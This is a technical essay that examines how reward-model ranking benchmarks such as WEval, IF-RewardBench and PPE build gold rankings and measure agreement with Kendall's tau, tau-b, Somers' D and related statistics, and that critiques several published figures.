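| Compared with the answer to a prompt with | Meets more | Meets the same number | Meets fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Four deletions | 89% | 9% | 2% |

With these numbers, the gold ranking would be reliable for answers far apart in the order but poor for neighbors.

To answer this worry, Ren and colleagues had three annotators rank the answers by how well they met the original requirements. Their ranking has a correlation of 95.7 with the gold ranking, where 100 is perfect agreement, meaning they ordered 97.9% of pairs the same way. They reproduced the whole ranking for 79.4% of queries and reversed about 0.2 of the ten pairs per query on average, so when the rankings differed, it was usually by a single pair.

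This is strong evidence that chance rarely upsets the order and that the example's 40% is much too high. The likely reason is that the requirements are so specific. A model will seldom produce exactly five sentences or two statistics unless asked to.

The human test is weaker evidence that the gold ranking is in the right order. Annotators were told to rank an answer higher if it met more requirements, and to put this ahead of general impressions such as fluency or helpfulness. They therefore applied the same rule as the gold ranking, which counts all requirements equally. Readers using their own criteria might prefer an answer that misses two minor requirements to one that ignores its intended audience.

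Counting also orders pairs that Pareto dominance would leave open. One prompt might lack only the word limit, while another keeps the limit but lacks the requests for metaphors and bullet points. The answer to the first prompt ranks higher because that prompt has fewer deletions, even if the answer is twice the permitted length. Such cases are common if the deletions for each prompt are independent, as Ren and colleagues' description suggests. Even if every answer met exactly the requirements in its own prompt, Pareto dominance would order only 7.1 of the ten pairs on average. The order of the other 2.9 depends on giving all requirements equal weight.

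Deleting a requirement from a prompt can also change the length of the answer. An answer may get longer without a word limit and shorter without a request for a counterargument. If answers to fuller prompts tend to be either longer or shorter, a reward model could recover part of the gold order from length alone. Ren and colleagues do not report a length comparison like the one for IF-RewardBench.

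The gold order also doesn't show which requirement determined a pair's order, because most pairs differ in several. Only the pair comparing no deletions with one deletion isolates a single requirement. WEval has 550 such pairs, or about 138 for each of its four requirement types if the deletions are spread evenly. That would be enough for a rough score per type, but Ren and colleagues publish only overall scores for the reward models.

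### Answers from one model or from several

The methods also differ in whether the competing answers come from the same model:

| Source of the gold ranking | Answers per prompt | Who wrote them | Pairs with a gold order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in PPE | 2 | Two different models | 1 of 1 |
| Programs in PPE | 32 | One of four models | At most 256 of 496 |
| RewardBench 2, except Ties | 4 | One model in Precise Instruction Following, mostly mixed elsewhere | 3 of 6 |
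| Verdicts in IF-RewardBench | About 7 | One of 16 models | About 11 of 22 |
| Dropout in WEval | 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 10 |

Taking all the answers from one model is closer to how developers use reward models, since both best-of-N sampling and GRPO compare answers from a single policy. It also prevents a reward model from finding the right answer by recognizing a stronger model's style, which might happen with mixed answers because models differ in layout, length and polish. This is a particular risk in the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, where many of the bad answers had to come from weaker models.

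Mixing answers from different language models can also favor some reward models over others. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight models to 977 prompts and ranked them with many reward models. The reward models slightly favored answers from the language model they were built from or its relatives. A reward model built from Llama would score slightly better on the benchmark when the right answer came from Llama, and slightly worse when a wrong one did. To limit this effect, Malik and colleagues drew answers from 20 models in total.

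For factual errors, it seems to matter less whether the answers come from one model or several. Malik and colleagues built Factuality sets both ways. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. They chose answers from several models to match most of the other domains.

If a whole benchmark uses a single model, its results may depend on which model that is. Ren and colleagues tested this by rebuilding WEval with answers from GPT-4o and from Gemini 2.5 Pro and running four reward models on each version. The four ranked in the same order with Gemini's answers as with DeepSeek-R1's, but GPT-4o's answers reversed the bottom two. Wen and colleagues reduce this dependence by using one model per instruction but 16 models across the benchmark, from small open models to GPT-5.

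## Measuring agreement: Kendall's tau and its alternatives

A gold ranking puts the answers to a prompt in order, and so do a reward model's scores. Ranking benchmarks usually measure how well the two orders agree by comparing the answers in pairs. Five answers make ten pairs, and the orders agree on a pair when the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that ranks higher in the gold ranking.

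Let C be the number of pairs in the right order and W the number in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, divides the difference by the number of pairs among n answers:

tau = (C − W) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A random order gets 0 on average. Without ties, every pair counts toward either C or W, so

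pairwise accuracy = C / (C + W) = (1 + tau) / 2

A tau of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the right order. Tau and pairwise accuracy carry the same information, but a tau of 0.2 looks worse than the equivalent accuracy of 60%.

### Two rankings of the same five answers

A model that ranks the best answer first can have a lower tau than one that doesn't. Suppose five answers are numbered from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and model P ranks them 1-5-4-3-2 while model Q ranks them 2-1-3-4-5. P gets the four pairs that include answer 1 right and reverses the other six, so its tau is (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2. Q reverses only answers 1 and 2 and gets the other nine pairs right, so its tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

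Four other measures describe the same rankings:

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model gives its highest score to the best answer.
- Exact match is the share of prompts for which it reproduces the whole gold ranking.
- The share of answers in the right position counts those with the same rank in both orders.
- Spearman's rho uses the distance d between an answer's two ranks: rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

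P puts answers 2 and 5 three places from where they belong and answers 3 and 4 one place away. The squared distances add up to 20, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0.

| Measure | P: 1-5-4-3-2 | Q: 2-1-3-4-5 | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Spearman's rho | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 100% | 0% | 20% |
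| Share in the right position | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Exact match | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The share of answers in the right position is an erratic measure of agreement. The order 5-2-3-4-1 swaps the best and worst answers and has a tau of −0.4, but it scores 60%, the same as Q. The order 2-3-4-5-1 scores 0%, although its tau is 0.2. Exact match gives a single swap the same score as a complete reversal.

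For WEval, Ren and colleagues report tau multiplied by 100, exact match, and IL, which they define as the share of answers in the right position. Their published IL figures don't fit this definition. Their annotators reproduced the whole gold ranking for 79.4% of queries. Any other ranking has at least two of the five answers out of place, so IL can be at most 79.4 + 0.6 × 20.6 = 91.8%. The published figure is 97.9%, which is the pairwise accuracy implied by the annotators' tau of 0.957. The table's other IL figures also match pairwise accuracy to within one percentage point, so IL is probably pairwise accuracy and adds no information beyond tau.

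A judge that compares two answers at a time doesn't directly produce a ranking. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking can agree with all three choices. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues have such judges compare every pair of answers, then convert the results into Elo ratings. Tau measures how closely the order of these ratings matches the gold ranking, but that order can contradict some of the judge's own choices.

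### Which measure suits which use

Best-of-N sampling uses only the top of a ranking, but top-1 accuracy on five answers applies only to best-of-5. If a developer samples two of the five, the chance of picking the better one is the pairwise accuracy. The next table covers every group of two, three, four or five answers from the example, with a quality of 5 for the best answer and 1 for the worst.

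| Answers sampled | P picks the best one | Q picks the best one | Average quality, P | Average quality, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 40% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 |

With two answers, P does no better than a random choice, which also averages 3.0. With five, P always picks the best answer. Q never does, but top-1 accuracy doesn't show that Q loses only one point of quality.

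Measuring the quality of the chosen answer avoids both problems. Frick and colleagues do this in PPE with a best-of-K curve, which shows how often the reward model picks a correct answer from K candidates, for K from 1 to 32. They report the curve's highest point, its value at 32, and the average squared gap between the pick and the best answer available. If the curve peaks and then falls, the picks get worse as K grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates.

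Group-based training such as GRPO uses the whole ranking. If P's scores are evenly spaced, GRPO trains the policy toward the worst answer, with an advantage of +0.71, and most strongly away from the second best, with −1.41. Q's one mistake only gives the second-best answer a larger push than the best. Q is therefore the better reward model for this kind of training, and tau ranks it higher, while top-1 accuracy does not.

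Either model can do better under DPO, depending on how the developer builds the pairs. With the random-rank pairs that Frick and colleagues used, P would always put the best answer first, so all its pairs would be correct despite its negative tau. Q would rank answer 2 above answer 1 in a quarter of its pairs, and those pairs would train the policy in the wrong direction.

### What tau misses about the gaps between scores

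Tau is still an incomplete guide to GRPO, whose advantages also depend on the gaps between scores. Here are three sets of scores for answers 1 to 5:

| Scores | Tau | Pearson's r | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71, −1.41 |
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7, 0 | 1 | 0.72 | +0.54, +0.51, +0.49, +0.46, −2.00 |
| 9.9, 10, 9.8, 9.7, 0 | 0.8 | 0.72 | +0.51, +0.54, +0.49, +0.46, −2.00 |

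The scores in the top two rows both have a perfect tau, but they would train a policy differently. Those in the second row push the policy away from the worst answer and hardly distinguish among the other four. The third row swaps two nearly equal scores, which lowers tau to 0.8 but changes no advantage by more than 0.03.

Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, does account for the gaps between scores. It is the covariance of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. The table compares each set of scores with gold qualities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If we also compute advantages from the gold qualities, r is the average product of the reward model's advantages and the gold advantages, which makes it a natural measure for GRPO.

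Pearson's r doesn't suit a gold ranking because it needs gold scores with meaningful gaps between them, and a ranking gives only an order. It is also sensitive to outliers. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) show in *Ties Matter* that one extreme point can raise r to 0.99 for a noisy set of scores, while Kendall's tau stays at 0.82.

### Ties

A judge that works through a checklist often gives two answers exactly the same score, which a scalar reward model seldom does. In IF-RewardBench, such a judge scores an answer by the share of requirements it marks as met, so a prompt with five requirements allows only six different scores.

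Let M be the number of pairs that only the reward model ties, and G the number that only the gold ranking ties. The original tau, also known as tau-a, keeps all pairs in the denominator, so even a perfect reward model scores below 1 if the gold ranking has ties. Kendall's later version, tau-b, adjusts for this:

tau-b = (C − W) / √((C + W + G)(C + W + M))

Somers' D, which the sociologist Robert Somers proposed in 1962, treats the two orders differently. With the gold ranking as the reference, it leaves out pairs that the gold ranking ties and keeps those that only the reward model ties:

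Somers' D = (C − W) / (C + W + M)

The choice between tau-b and Somers' D can matter a lot. Suppose the gold ranking orders 11 pairs, and a judge gets five right and ties the other six. Tau-b over these pairs is 5 / √(5 × 11) = 0.67, and Somers' D is 5/11 = 0.45. If the judge broke its ties by flipping a coin, it would get eight pairs right and three wrong on average, and both measures would average 0.45. The coin adds no information about the answers, so it shouldn't change the average score. Somers' D meets this requirement, but tau-b is higher when the judge leaves the pairs tied.

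IF-RewardBench uses tau-b both for judges that score by checklist and for scalar reward models. This is a concern because, if the two were equally good at telling answers apart, the judges would score higher because of their ties.

Pairwise accuracy also needs a rule for ties. Half credit for each tie gives the judge in the example 8 out of 11, or 73%, which equals (1 + Somers' D) / 2. A stricter rule gives credit only if the preferred answer has the higher score. Under that rule the judge gets 45%, worse than chance, even though it put no pair in the wrong order. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognize answers suited to a particular user. It applies the strict rule to scalar models, which produce so few ties that the rule does little harm.

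### The debate in machine translation

Machine translation researchers ran into these problems earlier because they also test automatic scores against human judgments. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a regular contest for these scoring programs, called metrics, and has used several versions of tau. In the 2022 data that Deutsch and colleagues analyzed, expert translators had marked the errors in each translation. For English to German, 53% of the pairs were tied, and in most of those neither translation had any errors.

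The metrics differed just as much in how often they produced ties. On the same language pair, one based on GPT-4 tied 69.6% of pairs of translations, while Metric-X, which predicts a decimal number, tied 0.7%. Deutsch and colleagues argue that recognizing when two translations are equally good is a skill, and that no existing version of tau directly rewards it.

In their example, human raters give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which keeps the four-way tie but reverses the last pair. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which wrongly ranks all six pairs of tied translations. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first metric, which has one pair wrong, and 0.77 for the second, which has six wrong.

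They propose counting a pair as correct if the metric either orders it correctly or correctly ties it. With B for the pairs that both sides tie, this is

accuracy with ties = (C + B) / (C + W + G + M + B)

The metric with one mistake now gets 14 out of 15, or 0.93, and the other gets 9 out of 15, or 0.60. But this measure puts metrics that never produce ties at a disadvantage, so Deutsch and colleagues treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. For each metric, they choose the threshold that gives it the best result. They call this tie calibration.

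Their proposal suits a reward-model benchmark only if a gold tie means two answers are equally good. That is true in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, but not for pairs that a gold ranking merely leaves unordered. For example, one of two correct solutions to a math problem in PPE may explain the problem better, and a reward model shouldn't lose points for scoring it higher.

Ties can also make tau-b impossible to calculate. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is zero divided by zero, and researchers usually drop the sentence from the average. Deutsch and colleagues show that a contestant could exploit this. They rounded Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width buckets, which produced ties mainly in sentences whose translations were hard to tell apart. Many of those sentences dropped out of the average, and the average correlation rose by a large margin.

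A judge can also get this advantage just by being lenient. If it marks every requirement as met in all the answers to a prompt, they all get the same score. This could easily happen in IF-RewardBench, where the answers meet about three-quarters of their requirements. Dropping such a prompt would hide the judge's failure to detect any violation. Counting the prompt as 0 would be fairer, since the gold ranking orders at least one pair of answers to every prompt.

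### Partial orders

On average, only 10.86 of the roughly 21.9 pairs per prompt in IF-RewardBench have a gold order. Wen and colleagues calculate tau-b for each prompt without saying how they handle the unordered pairs in the formula.

One option is to leave out the unordered pairs, so that a judge with no ties that gets every ordered pair right scores 1. The other is to count them as gold ties, which puts them in G. The same judge would then score only √(10.86 / 21.9) = 0.70, because the formula penalizes every difference in its scores for unordered answers. The meaning of a published figure depends on this choice. For a judge without ties, a tau-b of 0.5 implies a pairwise accuracy of 75% if the unordered pairs are left out, but about 85% if they count as ties.

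Leaving unordered pairs out makes more sense than counting them as ties, because Pareto dominance can produce orderings that no set of gold scores can match. In the earlier example, cover letter A keeps the word limit and the formal tone and mentions two previous jobs, while letter B mentions the jobs and includes a phone number. A third letter, D, keeps the word limit and mentions the jobs but is informal and has no phone number. A dominates D, and B is unordered against both. Gold scores that tie B with both A and D must also tie A with D, so they can't put A above D.

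This matters in practice because standard software for tau-b takes two lists of scores. If the gold score were the number of requirements met, A would still rank above B. To preserve the partial order, a program has to go through the pairs one by one.

### Why benchmarks calculate tau separately for each prompt

A reward model's scores for different prompts are not comparable, so combining the answers to all of a benchmark's prompts into one list and calculating a single tau can give a misleading result.

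Suppose three answers to one prompt meet 3, 2 and 1 requirements, and three to another prompt meet 6, 5 and 4. One reward model ranks the answers within each group perfectly but scores the first group higher overall. Another ranks the answers within each group in reverse order but scores the second group higher overall.

| | Perfect within each prompt | Reversed within each prompt |
|---|---|---|
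| Scores for answers meeting 3, 2, 1 | 9, 8, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Scores for answers meeting 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Average of the two taus | 1 | −1 |
| Tau of the combined list | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The combined list has six pairs within prompts and nine across them. Because more of the pairs are across prompts, the reward model that ranks every within-prompt pair wrong gets the better score, even though best-of-N and GRPO never compare responses to different prompts.

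Rescaling the scores for each prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. One of PPE's measures is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. Before calculating it, Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose two prompts have 32 answers each, with 28 right on the easy prompt and 4 right on the hard one, and a reward model puts every right answer above every wrong one in evenly spaced steps. The lowest right answer to the easy prompt gets 0.13, and the highest wrong answer to the hard prompt gets 0.87. Combining the two prompts gives an AUC of 0.72, even though the reward model made no mistakes within either.

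According to Deutsch and colleagues, the translation conference WMT has usually calculated a correlation for each source sentence and averaged the results, but it calculated a single correlation over a combined list in 2021 and reported both in 2022.

A single prompt's tau is very noisy. For random orders of n answers, its standard deviation is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

If a reward model ranks five answers at random, tau has a standard deviation of 0.41, so a tau of 0.4 on one prompt is little evidence that a model does better than chance. WEval appears to have 550 queries, and averaging tau over that many reduces the standard deviation for a random reward model to 0.02.

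Averaging by prompt also gives each prompt the same weight, even if the gold ranking orders few of its pairs. If a judge gets the only ordered pair right on one prompt and 10 of 20 on another, its taus are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Over all 21 pairs, (C − W) / (C + W) is 0.05. Averaging over pairs gives more weight to prompts with many ordered pairs. Neither weighting is more correct, so a benchmark with a partial order should report which average it uses.

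### Three levels of rank correlation

Papers on reward models use rank correlation for three different purposes:

| What is in order | Compared with | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt, by the reward model's scores | The gold ranking | 5 in WEval, about 7 in IF-RewardBench |
| Language models, by how often the reward model prefers their answers | Their order according to human votes | 20 in PPE |
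| Reward models, by benchmark score | Their order by results in use | 15 in IF-RewardBench, 6 in Personalized RewardBench |

Ordering language models is possible in PPE because each vote also records which two models wrote the answers. Frick and colleagues rank the 20 models by each reward model's preferences and compare this ranking with the voters', using both tau and Spearman's rho. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their announcement of the benchmark, list the results for hard prompts, including these:

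| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Tau over 20 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 |
| Baseline that picks the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.29 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of the models listed, yet it ranks the language models slightly better than Athene-RM-70B does. Each language model appears in about 500 of these pairs, so mistakes about single answers can cancel out if they don't consistently favor particular language models. The length baseline's mistakes don't cancel out, because some language models regularly write longer answers than others.

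A high tau at this level therefore shows that a reward model can help compare finished language models, but not that it can order several answers from one policy, which is what training requires. Frick and colleagues found almost no relation between this tau and the quality of the policies they trained.

Correlations between benchmark scores and results in use usually involve few reward models. Wen and colleagues use Somers' D to compare 15 judges' benchmark scores with the quality of the answers those judges pick in best-of-8 sampling. When several answers tie for a judge's top score, Wen and colleagues average their quality.

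Ma and colleagues compare how six reward models rank on their benchmark with how the same models rank in best-of-16 sampling. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.26, and normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is 0.92. NDCG comes from research on search engines and gives most weight to the top of a list. It is usually calculated by dividing each item's relevance by log₂(position + 1), adding up the results, and dividing that sum by the sum for the ideal order.

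The NDCG of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks beside the rho of 0.26, because NDCG does not start from zero. If relevance runs from 6 for the best reward model to 1 for the worst, a completely reversed order still scores 0.70. Other definitions of relevance change this minimum, but it stays above zero as long as the relevances are positive. For random orders, rho has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.45 for six reward models, so a value of 0.26 could easily arise by chance.

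Ma and colleagues defend the reliability of their rankings by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs in each subject area. Using that many pairs makes each accuracy estimate more precise, but they still compute the correlation over only six reward models.

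## What two ranking benchmarks found

The two benchmarks that test rankings, IF-RewardBench and WEval, give very different results. As a judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct orders 97% of WEval's answer pairs correctly, but it does only slightly better than chance on IF-RewardBench when it compares answers without a checklist.

### IF-RewardBench with a checklist

Wen and colleagues tested 14 general language models as judges, along with eight dedicated reward models. The judges worked in two ways. In the first, a judge received the prompt, one answer and the corrected checklist, and marked each requirement as met or not met in a single pass. The answer's score was the share of requirements marked as met, and these scores determined the ranking. For comparison, people who had not helped build the benchmark did the same task.

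The table gives tau-b for these people and for ten of the judges.

| Judge, with a checklist | Single message | Longer conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.761 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.639 | 0.570 | 0.619 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 | 0.510 | 0.523 | 0.519 |
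| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.409 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.352 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.276 | 0.230 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.244 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.172 | 0.089 |

The average gives the three columns equal weight, although single messages make up nearly half of the benchmark.

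The human score is below 1 partly because careful readers sometimes disagree with the gold verdicts, and one changed verdict can tie or reverse a pair. A judge could therefore score higher than 0.755, but none of the judges tested came close, and most of the open models scored below 0.4.

Within each family the larger model scores higher, and Wen and colleagues call model size a key driver of performance. But Qwen-3-8B scores higher than Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nine times its size and a generation older. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better. Anyone can test them with the data and scoring programs that Wen and colleagues have released.

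### Ranking without a checklist

In the second version, the judges compared the answers two at a time, without the checklist. The dedicated reward models were tested only this way, since they are not built to use a checklist. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 are missing from the published results.

| Model, without a checklist | Kind | Single message | Longer conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
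| Gemini-3-Flash | Judge | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | Judge | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judge | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | Judge | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 | 0.270 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Judge | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.124 |
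| RRM-32B | Generative | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Judge | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 | 0.054 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Judge | 0.052 | 0.097 | −0.003 | 0.048 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | Generative | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

The best dedicated reward model, from Skywork AI, reaches only 0.133. If it produces no ties, it gets 57% of the ordered pairs right, or 59% if the calculation counts unordered pairs as gold ties. A model that ranked answers at random would usually score within about 0.03 of zero, so M-Prometheus-14B, at 0.020, may be no better than random.

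Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalize poorly. The scores support this, but the comparison favors the judges. The judges were prompted to put instruction following first and to ignore the order and length of the answers unless these affected it. A scalar reward model can't take such directions, so its score reflects the preferences it learned in training. The judges also used far more computation because they compared every pair of answers. Only the strongest judges are clearly ahead. The eight-billion-parameter Skywork model scores about the same as Qwen-3-32B and higher than two judges with 70 billion parameters or more.

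Every judge tested with and without the checklist scores higher on average with it, but for the stronger judges the gain comes almost entirely from conversations and system prompts. On single messages, Gemini-3-Flash scores 0.589 without the checklist and 0.561 with it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also does slightly better without it. With the checklist, DeepSeek-V3.2 rises from 0.257 to 0.412 on longer conversations and from 0.208 to 0.415 on system prompts.

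Wen and colleagues suggest this is probably because judges have trouble finding the requirements in complex instructions. In a conversation, the requirements may be scattered over several turns instead of collected in a single message. Most judges also rank the answers backwards when the user contradicts the system prompt.

Weaker judges gain from the checklist on single messages too. Qwen-2.5-72B's tau-b rises from 0.052 to 0.149, though some of that gain may come from the metric, since checklist scores often tie and tau-b penalizes ties only lightly.

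Three of the five scalar reward models, including the two best, score higher on longer conversations than on single messages, so conversation history does not make ranking harder for every kind of model.

### Harder prompts, stronger answers and more computation

Judges also do worse as the number of requirements grows, and when a conversation reaches four or more turns. Extra requirements hurt even if each one is easy, because each verdict is another chance for error. Suppose answer A meets every requirement and answer B misses one. The judge grades that requirement correctly for both answers, but wrongly fails each answer on 10% of the others. Answer A then scores higher 84% of the time with three requirements, and 67% with ten.

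Answers from stronger models are also harder to rank. Wen and colleagues grouped their 16 answer-writing models into small, medium and large open models and proprietary ones. The judges' performance fell as the answer-writing models got stronger, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the answers being better and varying less. Small and medium models wrote the answers for 582 of the 842 instructions, and proprietary models for 107. The published averages therefore probably overstate how well these judges would rank answers from a leading model.

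More computation helps a judge up to a point. Wen and colleagues took two judges that normally reason in writing before they answer and switched the reasoning off. They also left the reasoning on, had each judge repeat its verdicts several times, and took the majority verdict.

| Setting | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, no checklist | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
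| No reasoning | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.106 |
| Reasoning | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| Majority of 7 | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |
| Majority of 9 | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Removing reasoning hurts GLM-4.6 with a checklist the most, cutting its score by a third. Voting brings smaller gains, nearly all of them by the fifth vote. Even with voting, GLM-4.6 scores below a single run of GPT-5-mini.

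Voting can only remove errors that vary between attempts. If a judge got each verdict wrong 20% of the time at random, a majority of five would be wrong 6% of the time. Voting would not help if the judge misread the same requirement in the same way every time. The small gains suggest that most of these judges' errors repeat across attempts.

### WEval's results

The scores on WEval are much higher. Ren and colleagues tested two general models as judges, three existing reward models and their own 7B model. Their table gives tau multiplied by 100 and the rate of exact matches, and the other two columns here are derived from those figures. In the last column, a tied pair counts as half a reversed pair.

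| Model | Tau × 100 | Pairs in the right order | Exact match | Reversed pairs per imperfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.7 | 97.9% | 79.4% | 1.0 |
| Dropout-trained model, 7B | 94.6 | 97.3% | 78.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 93.6 | 96.8% | 78.7% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 85.4 | 92.7% | 60.9% | 1.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 91.3% | 45.3% | 1.6 |
| Writing-Critic-7B | 80.6 | 90.3% | 42.7% | 1.7 |
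| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 87.7% | 32.9% | 1.8 |

Qwen2.5-72B reproduces the whole gold ranking slightly more often than Ren and colleagues' own 7B model, although they write that their model leads on every measure. The difference is about four queries out of 550, too few to separate the two. The 7B model has a higher tau because its mistakes are smaller when it gets a ranking wrong.

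The 7B model also had an advantage, because Ren and colleagues trained it with the method that produces WEval's gold rankings. In each training pair, the chosen answer was written for a full prompt and the rejected answer for a prompt with requirements deleted. The model thus learned to detect the kind of difference that WEval measures. Its training instructions also come from WildChat, which supplied some of WEval's queries. The other models did not have this training, so the comparison does not show that the 7B model would be better at judging writing in general.

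Ren and colleagues applied the same training to a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Base, and compared the trained and untrained versions on the original RewardBench, which gives some evidence about other tasks.

| RewardBench section | Before dropout training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.9 | 97.8 |
| Chat Hard | 67.3 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Reasoning | 84.3 | 93.4 |
| Average | 83.1 | 85.3 |

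The Reasoning score rose by nine points, so the training taught something useful beyond WEval. The Chat Hard score did not improve. It fell by 2.4 points, or about 11 pairs, which could be chance. The lack of a gain is surprising because many of the wrong answers in Chat Hard respond to a slightly different instruction, and dropout training should teach the model to recognize such answers.

The July 2026 conference version of the paper may contain different figures. In its abstract, Ren and colleagues call the benchmark W²Bench and count seven requirement types instead of four.

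### The position metric

WEval's third measure, IL, is too high to be the share of answers in the right position, and not only for the human annotators. An imperfect ranking has at most three of the five answers in place, so with E as the percentage of exact matches, the largest possible value is

E + 0.6 × (100 − E) = 60 + 0.4 × E

| Model | Largest possible IL | Published IL | Pairwise accuracy |
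|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout-trained model, 7B | 91.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 84.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.2 | 88.7 | 87.7 |

All 15 IL values that Ren and colleagues publish, across three versions of the benchmark, break this limit. Where these values differ from pairwise accuracy, they are always slightly higher, as they would be if a program counted tied pairs as correct.

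The error makes the weaker models look better than they are. The Skywork model puts between 33% and 73% of answers in their proper place, not the nearly 90% that its IL of 88.7 suggests. The lower figure assumes that every imperfect ranking has all five answers out of place.

### When another model writes the answers

The next table compares the main version of WEval with the two rebuilt versions. Each cell gives tau × 100, followed by the percentage of exact matches.

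| Model | DeepSeek-R1's answers | GPT-4o's answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout-trained model, 7B | 94.6 / 78.0 | 92.5 / 76.0 | 91.2 / 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 85.4 / 60.9 | 83.5 / 59.6 | 84.2 / 59.6 |
| Writing-Critic-7B | 80.6 / 42.7 | 80.6 / 43.5 | 80.6 / 41.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 / 32.9 | 82.8 / 44.0 | 79.5 / 43.5 |

Ren and colleagues describe the order of the models as highly consistent, and the top two keep their places. But the Skywork model gains 7.4 points when GPT-4o writes the answers, and overtakes Writing-Critic-7B. Only one gap between neighboring reward models in the main results is larger than 7.4 points. With Gemini's answers, Writing-Critic-7B has the higher tau but the Skywork model has more exact matches, so their order depends on the measure. A difference of a few points on WEval is therefore weak evidence that one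 reward model is better than another.

The table's row for Writing-Critic-7B looks wrong. Its tau is exactly 80.6 on all three sets of answers, and its IL is also the same each time, but its exact matches vary. A new set of 550 rankings would normally move the average by about a point, so two of these values may be copying mistakes. If so, the bottom two models may not really swap places.

### Why the two benchmarks give such different levels

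Three models appear in both benchmarks. The table puts all the scores on the usual scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | WEval | IF-RewardBench, no checklist | IF-RewardBench, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.957 | Not tested | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.936 | 0.048 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.854 | 0.041 | 0.094 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.754 | 0.133 | Not tested |

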